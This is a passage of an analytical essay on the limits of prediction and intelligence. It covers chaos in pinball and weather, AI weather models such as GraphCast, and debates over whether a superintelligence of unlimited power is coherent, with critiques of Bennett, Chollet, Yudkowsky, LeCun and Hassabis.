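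If someone measures the ball's position to a tenth of a millimetre, the error grows to a centimetre after two bounces. With a measurement accurate to the width of an atom, a million times better, the error takes eight bounces to grow that large. Quantum mechanics prevents anyone from knowing both the position and the velocity exactly. For an 80-gram ball, this leaves an error of about 10^(−17) metres over the tenth of a second between bounces, which grows to a centimetre after some 15 bounces. Better measurement cannot extend the forecast beyond that point, and in practice vibrations and air currents would ruin it much sooner.

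An agent that can't forecast a single game may still learn, from watching thousands, how often the ball ends up in each part of the table. Heninger and Johnson accept that a superintelligence might be better at such statistics than people are, but they add that in some chaotic systems the statistics themselves change unpredictably or depend on how the system started.

### Steering what one cannot forecast

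The calculation assumes that nobody touches the ball. In the discussion of Heninger and Johnson's essay, one reader objected that an expert player keeps the ball where the flippers can control it and away from the more chaotic parts of the table. People similarly prepare for whatever weather comes, as well as forecasting it. Another reader called chaotic systems steerable, because an agent that knows a system's state and dynamics well enough can redirect it with a very weak push.

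Suppose the player measures the ball's position to a tenth of a millimetre before every bounce. Each bounce multiplies the error by ten, so it grows to about a millimetre, and a nudge of that size puts the ball back on its intended path. The player can keep doing this indefinitely without forecasting more than one bounce ahead. This takes at least log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits of new information per bounce, consistent with the link between observation and control.

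Other readers pointed out drawbacks. An agent that loses contact with a chaotic system soon loses control of it. A rival that reacts faster can undo the agent's small pushes, and it can base its moves on random events that the agent cannot see. One reader insisted that no agent can control more than it can predict. That is true of each step, but the steps can be short. The prediction horizon therefore limits how long an agent can leave a system alone, which is much less restrictive than limiting what the agent can achieve.

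A critic also objected that the essay combines the claim that a superintelligence would not be omniscient with the claim that there may be little room above human ability. The critic imagined an AI equivalent to ten trillion unusually smart people working together at a hundred times human speed, which could not forecast everything but would far exceed humans. Heninger and Johnson acknowledge that many tasks leave ample room for improvement. Their argument establishes a low limit on performance only for particular tasks, such as predicting the twentieth bounce of an untouched ball.

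### The two-week estimate

*Exploring the Origin of the Two-Week Predictability Limit* traces the familiar limit on weather forecasts to the Mintz–Arakawa model, an early computer model of the atmosphere in which errors doubled every five days. Researchers in the 1960s extrapolated from this to a limit of about two weeks. Two weeks is just under three doublings, so the starting error would have been about a seventh of the largest error tolerated. If errors always doubled at that rate, better observations would have extended the limit.

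Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist and one of the founders of chaos theory, gave a reason to expect a limit on how far ahead weather can be predicted, even with better observations. His 1969 paper, *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion*, used a simple mathematical model in which each size of weather system had its own limit. Individual clouds were predictable for about an hour, storm-sized systems for a few days, and the largest patterns for a few weeks.

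The reason is that errors grow faster in smaller systems. Suppose an error takes four days to spread from storms to the largest patterns, two days to spread to storms from systems half their size, one day for the next step down, and so on. The total time is less than eight days, however small the system in which the error begins. In an atmosphere like this, the growth rate λ rises as the initial error δ falls, so better measurements eventually add almost no time to the forecast. Researchers call this the real butterfly effect, to distinguish it from ordinary chaos.

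In *Climatic Predictability*, Lorenz (1975) estimated how quickly errors grow in weather forecasts. Errors in the smallest systems reach their full size within a fraction of a day. After about a day, they have produced errors of roughly one degree and one metre per second in the larger patterns. These errors then double every three days. Four doublings would take 12 days and turn an error of one degree into 16, although growth slows as errors get large. Lorenz concluded that day-to-day weather prediction seemed to have an absolute limit of "a few weeks".

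Lorenz's own calculations also contain evidence that tiny disturbances matter less than this suggests. Durran and Weyn (2016) point out that in his 1969 model, errors of equal absolute size degraded the forecast by similar amounts whether they started in the smallest weather systems or the largest. As long as forecasters make sizeable errors about the large patterns, a disturbance as small as a butterfly's wingbeat adds little to the forecast error.

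*What is the predictability limit of midlatitude weather?* (Zhang and Emanuel, 2019) tested the limit with much more detailed models. Useful forecasts reached about ten days, and making the starting error ten times smaller added up to five more days. A five-day gain would mean that errors double every day and a half. In a Penn State announcement, Fuqing Zhang put the ultimate limit at about two weeks on average.

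Better observations could remove some of the error in today's weather forecasts. The evidence for a final limit is weaker, because it comes largely from experiments that run a model twice from almost the same start and measure how the two runs diverge. This shows how chaotic the model is, which matches how chaotic the atmosphere is only if the model's errors grow as real ones do.

### Fitting the start after the event

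*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) examines whether any starting state would have led GraphCast to forecast the weather that followed. GraphCast is a neural network that learned to forecast from weather records for 1979 to 2015.

1. Take the best available reconstruction of the atmosphere at some moment in 2020, and let GraphCast forecast from it.
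2. Compare the forecast with what happened.
3. Work out how a small change to each number in the starting state would affect the error, and adjust them all slightly to reduce it.
4. Repeat this up to a hundred times for the first two days of weather, then extend the period by three days and continue.

They did this for 732 starting times, two for each day of the year, fitting 14 days of weather each time. At day ten the error was on average 86 per cent lower than in the ordinary forecasts, and at least 77 per cent lower in every case. For 61 of the starting times they used more precise arithmetic and fitted 32 days. Those forecasts stayed above a common threshold for useful skill until day 27.5. The average adjustments were about as large as the usual errors in estimates of the atmosphere's state.

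None of these was a forecast in the ordinary sense, because the method needs to know the weather it is supposed to predict. It searches for a starting state, within the error of the original measurements, from which the simulated weather follows the weather that was later observed. Vonich and Hakim say they have no way of finding such starting states in real time.

Vonich and Hakim argue that the result still matters, because if small-scale errors limited forecasts of the atmosphere to two weeks, no starting state should give a useful forecast for a month. Their argument would hold if the fitted states were closer to the truth, but those states might instead compensate for GraphCast's mistakes. To check, Vonich and Hakim gave the same states to another neural network, Pangu-Weather. At day four, its error fell by 21 per cent on average, compared with 62 per cent for GraphCast. The test somewhat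 understated the value of the fitted states, since Pangu-Weather can use only part of the information in them. Even so, much of the gain seems specific to GraphCast.

### A wrong start or a wrong model

*Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) distinguishes two sources of error in AI forecasts: uncertain starting data and flaws in the model. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) found that a good fit does not show which one caused the error. For 36 dates in 2017, they kept the starting data fixed and adjusted the AI weather model GraphCast using the known outcome.

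| What they adjusted | Reduction in error over ten days |
|---|---|
| Starting state | 79% |
| Model, with one correction for the whole forecast | 76% |
| Both together | 80% |
| Model, with a new correction each day | 87% |

At day ten, changing roughly 90,000 numbers in the model worked about as well as changing the 10.8 million numbers in the starting state. The daily corrections did best, but they could also most easily fit the peculiarities of one stretch of weather. Vonich and Hakim acknowledge that this makes their earlier interpretation of the 30-day result less certain, and that they can't say where meaningful fitting becomes overfitting.

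They then counted a change to the starting state only if it improved the forecasts of both GraphCast and Pangu-Weather. Changes that helped only GraphCast had to go into GraphCast's own settings. The improvement from the starting state alone fell from 79 to 31 per cent in GraphCast and rose from 14 to 21 per cent in Pangu-Weather. The new figures are a better guide to how much a more accurate start could help, though the two models may share some errors. The figures cover only the first ten days, so they are not evidence that forecasts can be useful at 30 days.

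### Models without butterflies

Another reason to doubt that GraphCast can reveal the limits of atmospheric prediction is that very small errors grow too slowly in AI weather models. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) tested four recent models and found that they struggled to reproduce the rapid early growth of such errors. It recommends building more physics into the models.

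Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, trace the problem to the training data, which leave out small and fast processes. They trained 12 copies of one network on an artificial system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Copies trained on all the variables at short intervals developed something like the butterfly effect. Copies trained on only the slow variables, at longer intervals, did not, and their errors grew at roughly an eighth of the true rate. Yet their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times more accurate.

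The same happened with Pangu-Weather. The version with 24-hour time steps gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days, while the version with one-hour steps did so for only 2.0 days. Hassanzadeh and colleagues suggest that the coarser models learn the average effect of small processes without having to track them. More physical realism might therefore make the forecasts worse.

This is encouraging for an agent smaller than its world, since leaving out detail can help it predict further ahead. But a model in which errors grow eight times too slowly will also make the world look far more predictable than it is. Vonich and Hakim suggest instead that small errors affect the large patterns only weakly in the real atmosphere too. In the artificial system, where the equations are known, the fast variables did drive the growth of errors in the slow ones, but nobody has settled the question for the atmosphere.

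Hassanzadeh and colleagues also trained networks to run the weather backwards. On real weather data, forecasts remained useful for 9.1 days and "backcasts" for 6.5. Friction and similar processes make different pasts converge on nearly the same present, so in principle errors grow explosively when such a system is run backwards. For an observer with approximate data, the past can be harder to work out than the future, although Laplace expected both to be equally clear to the intellect he imagined.

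Some supposed limits on prediction turned out to apply only to a particular method. One earlier estimate was that forecasting the weather from data alone would require about 10^30 years of records. It assumed that a forecaster would search the records for a day almost identical to today and predict that the same weather would follow. Neural networks instead learn general patterns in how weather develops, and about 40 years of records were enough for them to rival the best physics-based models.

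### People and forecasting contests

Human behaviour is harder to assess. Heninger and Johnson report that single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically in some circumstances but not others. It is not yet known whether the whole brain amplifies atomic-scale uncertainty into different decisions. Heninger and Johnson think it likely that some important aspects of behaviour are inherently unpredictable, which might make people harder to manipulate.

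Several readers were unconvinced, because human manipulators often succeed without predicting anyone's exact thoughts and can watch a person's reactions and adjust. One reader found some comfort in the manipulator's need for continued contact, since a retreat into nature might be enough to escape the influence. Like the pinball argument, this suggests that unpredictability protects people mainly while the manipulator is absent.

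Contests between human forecasters and AI systems can show who is better at predicting elections or wars, but not how much better the forecasts could be. Suppose a system gives each of a hundred events a probability of 70 per cent, and 70 of them happen. Its average squared error is 0.21, compared with 0.25 for someone who always says 50 per cent. Nobody could expect to do better if the events were like tosses of a biased coin, but if a better-informed forecaster could have told which 70 would happen, the lowest possible error was zero. The winner's score is only a rough upper limit on the unavoidable error, and nobody can rerun an election from almost the same starting conditions to see how often the result changes.

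### Tests with a known best score

Testing a learner on data from a process with a known limit on prediction shows whether the learner's errors come from ignorance or from that limit. *Predictability of Complex Systems* describes tests that use ε-machines to generate such data. An ε-machine is the smallest set of states that captures everything in a process's past that helps predict its future, so it determines the lowest error any predictor can achieve.

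Suppose a hidden coin toss sets a lamp every two seconds, with an 80 per cent chance of turning it on, and the lamp keeps its state until the next toss. A learner predicts the lamp's state once a second. If it always predicts "on", it is wrong 20 per cent of the time. If it always predicts a repeat of the last state, it is wrong 16 per cent of the time. A learner that notices that the lamp changes only every other second can work out when the tosses occur, so it makes mistakes only on the tosses and is wrong 10 per cent of the time. No learner that sees only the lamp can do better in the long run, and Solomonoff's mixture would approach the same figure. The learner that predicts repeats could therefore avoid 6 of its 16 percentage points of error if it knew the pattern, but the other 10 are unavoidable for any learner that sees only the lamp.

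Fano's inequality gives a lower bound on prediction error even when only the entropy of a process is known. Someone who knows the lamp's whole past still has an average of 0.36 bits of uncertainty about its next state, which implies an error of at least 7 per cent. The true minimum is 10 per cent, so someone relying on the bound alone could wrongly conclude that a learner with 10 per cent error can improve.

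## Whether a superintelligence of unlimited power is a coherent idea

Heninger and Johnson write that people often implicitly assume that a superintelligence would have practically unbounded power. Some critics answer that such a thing could not exist and that the danger from AI is therefore small. Whether they are right depends on what "unlimited power" means. It could mean any of four things:

- knowing everything
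- being able to do anything
- growing in intelligence without end
- exceeding humans by a vast but finite margin.

An objection to the idea of unlimited power may show that such power is self-contradictory, physically impossible, or merely hard to acquire.

### Knowing everything

The diagonal argument applies here too. If an agent has to answer yes or no to the question "Will your answer to this question be no?", it will be wrong either way, however intelligent it is.

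The agent could escape by staying silent, but silence does not give it more states. Like the three lamps that had to represent all ten, it must use at least one of its states to stand for several states of the whole universe. If the rest of the universe can vary while the agent's own state stays the same, complete knowledge of one's own universe is a contradiction, whatever the laws of physics.

Raye's *Universal Limits on Intelligence* also rules out omniscience on logical grounds, and adds that several theories can fit all the evidence. For instance, Bohmian mechanics and the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics make the same predictions but describe very different worlds. The second argument is weaker, because an agent might happen to believe the right theory even though it could not confirm it.

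### Being able to do anything

A superintelligence that could do literally anything could make a lock that nobody can ever open and then open it, which is a contradiction. Two agents also could not both have this power, since one might want a lamp on at noon and the other might want it off.

A defender can reply that the agent only needs to be able to do whatever involves no contradiction. But physics rules out some things that logic allows. An agent on Earth could not get an answer from the Andromeda galaxy within a year, because light takes about 2.5 million years to travel each way. Genewein and colleagues point out that nothing can produce some logically possible arrangements of matter in a finite space with finite energy.

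The defender can weaken the claim again and say only that the agent could do everything physics allows. No general argument rules this out, but the agent would still have to find a method for each task, collect the materials and finish in time.

### Growing without end

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good suggested that a machine better than any human at designing machines could build a better one, which could build a better one still. He called this an "intelligence explosion". The most extreme version is hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate itself rises with the quantity that grows:

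dx/dt = kx², so x(t) = x₀ / (1 − kx₀t)

The value becomes infinite at time 1/(kx₀). Suppose the first doubling of a machine's speed takes 12 months. The next doubling takes 6 months because the machine is now twice as fast, the one after that takes 3, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into 24 months.

Suppose that each doubling also requires an experiment that takes at least a month. The first four doublings take 22.5 months, and each later one takes a month. A chip that starts 10^31 times below Lloyd's speed limit per kilogram would then reach it after about 103 doublings, or roughly ten years. Further growth would require more matter, but the region an agent can reach expands no faster than light. Its volume therefore grows at most with the cube of time, which is eventually far slower than doubling every month. The accelerating expansion of the universe also puts all but a finite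 part of it out of reach.

Endless growth therefore conflicts with known physics, but it isn't a contradiction. It also need not lead to unlimited power. For example, a score that halves its distance from a fixed maximum every year rises forever without passing that maximum.

Genewein and colleagues expect growth in finite systems to slow down well before it becomes infinite, which gives an S-shaped curve, but they say nobody knows when this will happen in AI research. Before it stops, growth could still cause the dramatic change predicted by the "singularity hypothesis". The philosopher David Thorstad lists Good, David Chalmers and Nick Bostrom among the hypothesis's defenders. As he describes it, the hypothesis predicts a break in history after which our fate depends largely on how we interact with artificial agents.

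### Exceeding humans by a vast but finite margin

None of these arguments counts against machines that are vastly, but finitely, more capable than people. People cannot know everything, do anything or grow without end, yet they are far more capable than chimpanzees. Ruling out a similar gap between people and machines would require showing that people already perform close to the best possible level on most tasks.

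Heninger and Johnson describe two kinds of task at which greater intelligence gives little advantage. Some are so easy that people already do them almost perfectly, like playing tic-tac-toe, and others are so hard that nobody can do them well, like predicting the twentieth bounce of a pinball. Nobody has shown that most of the important tasks are of either kind.

In *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?* (2022), Wolpert argues that human abilities are extremely limited. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, so he expects evolution to have given people little more intelligence than they needed to survive as hunter-gatherers. He notes that our working memory holds only about seven items, a limit that a very simple computer easily exceeds. He also argues statistically that because every other species lacks the ability to understand all of physical reality, ours probably does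 too. He admits that this last argument is crude. It is the weakest part of his case, because humans are the only species known to have developed science and so are not typical.

Genewein and colleagues add that a computer program can run faster on better hardware, quickly share what it learns, and be copied exactly, including its memories. They think AI is unlikely to stop improving near the human level, at least if we count large groups of AI systems working together.

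A system could be vastly more capable than people even if there is no single scale of intelligence. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* criticises the assumption that all minds can be ranked from less to more intelligent, and predicts that even the most capable AI systems will sometimes fail at seemingly obvious tasks. A system with such weaknesses could still outperform people at nearly everything else, though it would be hard to say how much more intelligent it was overall.

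### Six limits and the treatment of ageing

Genewein and colleagues state that a superintelligence would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent, and they list six kinds of limit. They concede that it is hard to tell from the list whether a superintelligence could "cure" ageing, simulate a whole human brain, or restore the climate and biodiversity of pre-industrial times. The table shows why by applying each limit to ageing.

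| Kind of limit | What it covers | What it implies for a treatment that stops ageing |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamental physics | The speed of light, the energy needed to erase a bit, and the maximum speed and memory of a computer | No known law prevents a body from repairing itself indefinitely if it has a supply of energy |
| Real time | Experiments that no simulation can replace | Confirming that people live to 150 could take many decades, unless a quicker test proves reliable |
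| Physical manipulation | Arrangements of matter that nothing can build, and the time and resources needed to build the rest | The treatment would have to reach or replace trillions of cells |
| Ignorance, observability and controllability | Incomplete knowledge and measurements of finite precision | Doctors cannot track every molecule, but they may not need to |
| Computational complexity | Problems that take too many steps to solve | Nobody could test every combination of 400 drugs, but a good one might be much easier to find than the best one |
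| Logic | The halting problem and Gödel's incompleteness theorem | Probably nothing, since a treatment need not answer every mathematical question |

The limits in the table make some routes slow or impossible, but they don't show whether any route would succeed. Biology is a better guide than this list to whether a superintelligence could stop ageing.

### Intelligence without a body

Bennett (2023) argues in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* that it makes no sense to call software intelligent in isolation. He writes performance as f₃(f₂(f₁)), where f₁ is the software, f₂ is the interpreter that turns it into behaviour, and f₃ is the body and surroundings in which that behaviour succeeds or fails. If the interpreter swaps "left" and "right", a program that used to drive well will drive off the road. The program hasn't changed, so its success cannot be a property of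 the program alone.

Bennett calls the mistake "computational dualism", after René Descartes, who believed that an immaterial mind controlled the body through the pineal gland. His main example is AIXI. Whether AIXI is the most intelligent agent depends on the choice of universal machine.

Bennett's alternative treats the mind as part of the environment. Each physical system has a vocabulary, the finite set of facts it can express. A task determines which outcomes are correct for each input, and a policy is a statement that those outcomes have to satisfy. Suppose a robot has opened several red doors by pushing them. "A red door is pushed" and "something is pushed" both fit these examples, but the second statement is compatible with more situations, so Bennett calls it weaker. A robot that learns the weaker policy will also push a blue door. In earlier work, he proved that the weakest correct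 policy is the most likely to carry over to new tasks, if every task the vocabulary can express is equally likely.

The upper bound on intelligence is the weakest correct policy in the best possible vocabulary. Any system we can build is finite, so it cannot have a vocabulary of every possible fact. Bennett concludes that artificial general intelligence will be "safer, but more limited" than others have theorised.

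Bennett's criticism of disembodied software is sound, but it is easy to meet by specifying the computer, the sensors and the robot arm along with the program, and measuring how well the whole system performs. His upper bound does not show how close humans, who also have finite vocabularies, come to it. To show that AI will be safer, he would have to estimate how far a system that engineers can build could surpass people, which he does not do. His assumption that all tasks are equally likely is also doubtful as a description of the tasks an agent faces. He defends it on the grounds that nothing in the environment favors one goal over another.

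### Intelligence in a situation

In 2017 François Chollet, creator of the machine-learning library Keras, published an essay against the idea of an intelligence explosion. He argued that intelligence always depends on a body, an environment and a culture. As examples, he wrote that a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days, and that children who grow up without human contact do not develop normal human abilities. He also pointed out that people with exceptionally high IQs do not take over the world. He compared improving an agent's brain alone to speeding up the conveyor belt in a factory and expecting the whole line to produce more.

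Chollet also used the "no free lunch" principle to deny that general intelligence exists. Eliezer Yudkowsky answered with an example about coin tosses in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017). He compared rules like the three in the table. The counting rule is the simple counting predictor from Putnam's argument. The figures are total log losses in bits after 1,000 tosses, so lower is better.

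| Rule | 730 heads | 70 heads | 500 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always give heads 73 per cent | 841 | 1,789 | 1,172 |
| Count past heads and tails | 846 | 372 | 1,005 |
| Always give heads 50 per cent | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

No rule beats "always 50 per cent" when averaged over every possible sequence of tosses. But the counting rule does only about 5 bits worse on a fair coin, and 628 bits better on a coin that rarely lands heads. A person is more general still, because they would also notice if heads and tails alternated. Yudkowsky concludes that some learners are more general than others in a world full of regularities. This answers Chollet's use of the theorem, because nobody needs a learner that also succeeds in worlds without patterns.

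He also rejects the comparison with high-IQ humans. Human brains are all about the same size and design, so we can infer little from their differences about what a brain a hundred times larger could do. His favourite counterexample is AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without any human games and surpassed every human player after three days of playing against itself.

The conveyor belt is harder to dismiss. Yudkowsky imagines AI researchers who think 1,000 times faster but cannot speed up their computers to match, and guesses that their progress might be 50 times faster. If a share *s* of the work takes as long as before, the overall speed-up is

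1 / (s + (1 − s)/1000)

A speed-up of 50 requires *s*, the share of time spent waiting for experiments, to be about 2 per cent. If *s* is half, progress is only about twice as fast. Chollet's argument holds only if *s* is large and Yudkowsky's only if it is small, but neither measured it. The share probably differs between fields. A programmer can test a change in seconds, while a doctor may have to wait years to see whether a treatment works. As Yudkowsky notes, the sped-up researchers could also choose smaller experiments, which would reduce *s*.

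Chollet added that science has advanced at a roughly steady pace for decades, even though its discoveries help it advance. Yudkowsky broadly agreed about recent history but blamed human bureaucracy, which he did not expect to hold back a single unified agent. His explanation may be right, but he offered little evidence for it in his reply.

### General and universal intelligence

Yann LeCun, the AI researcher who was then leaving Meta, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had a similar dispute in December 2025. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, LeCun said on a podcast that human intelligence only seems general to us and is in fact very specialised. He gave the example of chess, where people lack the memory and speed to search through many possible moves.

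Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent. But he argued that brains and AI foundation models are approximate Turing machines, and that a general system of this kind could in theory learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data.

The idea of a superintelligence of unlimited power is too strong if taken literally. A universal Turing machine can run any program, but Putnam's argument shows that every computable learner fails to learn some computable sequence, however much time and memory it has. This limit may hardly matter in practice, because Legg's short predictor learns every sequence that is not extremely slow to compute.

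LeCun's example does not put a low limit on machines either. If people are bad at chess because they lack memory and speed, a machine with more of both can beat them, as chess programs do. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, proposes replacing the goal of artificial general intelligence with that of building systems that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do, and can also do useful things that humans can't. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept with superhuman adaptable intelligence* reports that Hassabis and Elon Musk had already objected to similar arguments. The two sides disagree about the word "general" and about how to build such systems, but both expect machines to outperform people.

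### Predicting an equal

Another argument for a limit is that an agent's future includes its own choices and those of other agents. The agent can't completely predict its own choices without already having made them, and equally capable agents may be predicting it while it predicts them.

Limits on prediction are less of a problem than they seem for a superintelligence's own choices. A person can decide to be in Paris on Friday without first predicting whether she will go, and by sticking to that decision she makes the future easier to predict.

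Equals are a more serious obstacle. Suppose Ann and Bob play matching pennies for a dollar a round, and Ann wins if the coins match. If Ann shows heads with probability *p* and Bob independently shows heads with probability *q*, Ann's chance of winning is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

If *q* is one half, this is one half whatever Ann does. Bob can therefore limit her to an even chance, and she can do the same to him.

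Now suppose both are excellent predictors, and each claims to guess the other's next move correctly 60 per cent of the time. Ann would win 60 per cent of the rounds by copying her guess, and Bob would win 60 per cent by doing the opposite of his. But each round has only one winner, so the two claims can't both be true. If Ann and Bob are equally able, each wins half of the rounds and neither beats chance, however intelligent they both are.

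If one player predicts better than the other, that player can profit. If Bob unwittingly shows heads 60 per cent of the time, Ann can expect to win $200 over 1,000 rounds by always showing heads. But if Bob notices and starts tossing his coin, even a superintelligence can expect to win only half the rounds, as long as it can't see how the coin has landed. We can therefore infer little about either player's intelligence from the limit in this game.

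Most contests don't reward random play. In chess, a player who chooses moves at random quickly loses to a good player. Being predictable helps agents who want the same thing, which is why drivers in a country all keep to the same side of the road. Two identical copies of a deterministic program will also make the same choice given the same inputs, although neither can predict the other by finishing the computation first.

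Raye concludes from Rice's theorem that intelligences cannot in general be transparent to each other. The theorem states that if the behaviour of some programs has a given property and that of others does not, no program can decide for every program whether its behaviour has that property. Two agents can still write a simple program that both can check, and then let it act for them.

The argument from matching pennies rules out perfect foresight in a world with several equals. If those equals were opponents, they could also limit what each of them could achieve. But a superintelligence that can't outguess its rivals may still outguess people, so a contest between superintelligences wouldn't necessarily protect people.

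### How much comfort a ceiling gives

Writers who warn about superintelligence usually define it in finite terms. Chollet's *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*, reprinted by the Lifeboat Foundation, opens by quoting Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". In the MIRI reply, Yudkowsky accepts that no mind can expand faster than light and that its growth must stop when it runs out of atoms and usable energy. He also says he is not aware of any major technical writer on the subject, including himself and Bostrom, ever claiming that an agent could solve problems independently of its environment. This is only secondhand evidence of Bostrom's view, from someone who broadly shares his concerns, and it is about the role of the environment rather than the limits of power.

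*Harmless supernova fallacy* (Yudkowsky, 2017), an entry on the website Arbital, describes the mistake of concluding that something is harmless because it has a limit. A supernova's energy is finite, but a flame-retardant suit won't protect anyone from it. One of the variants it lists is to point out that a supernova cannot burn through time itself, as if only a supernatural power could be dangerous. Another is to complain that nobody can say exactly what counts as "hot".

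The reply is correct, and it applies to the arguments against omniscience, omnipotence and endless growth, as well as to Bennett's inference from "more limited" to "safer". The analogy shows that a limit does not make something harmless, but it does not show how powerful a superintelligence would be. A candle and a supernova both have finite energy. We know that the supernova is dangerous because astronomers have measured how much energy it releases, and nobody has a comparable measurement for a superintelligence.

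Yudkowsky's examples go well beyond a modest advantage over people. He imagines an AI that works out how to design proteins and then builds whatever molecular machinery the laws of physics permit. It would then hardly need the human economy. In *That Alien Message*, his imaginary superintelligence considers general relativity after three frames of a falling apple. None of this is unlimited power, but the critics are partly right to see something close to it in the examples, even though the definitions are more careful.

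### When no limit is known

Conversely, a superintelligence may be unable to do something even though nobody has proved it impossible. The proof may just be hard to find. For example, nobody has found a fast method that always opens the safe with 400 switches and clues joined by "or", but nobody has proved that there isn't one. Even when a method exists for a task, it may require data that nobody has collected or more time than anyone has.

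Yudkowsky comes close to this mistake when he moves from AlphaGo Zero to an "AGI Zero". If one program could teach itself to surpass all human knowledge of Go, he sees no strong reason why another could not surpass the human grasp of how to do science, and he knows of no theorem that settles the matter. This is a fair reply to someone who claims to have proved such a program impossible, but it is weak evidence that one will exist.

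Go also differs from ageing in having short, exact rules, which let a computer play millions of games against itself and determine the winner of each. Nobody has rules for ageing exact enough to replace experiments on living things. A program might find such rules, design much better experiments or discover that far fewer are needed, but its success at Go does not show that it will.
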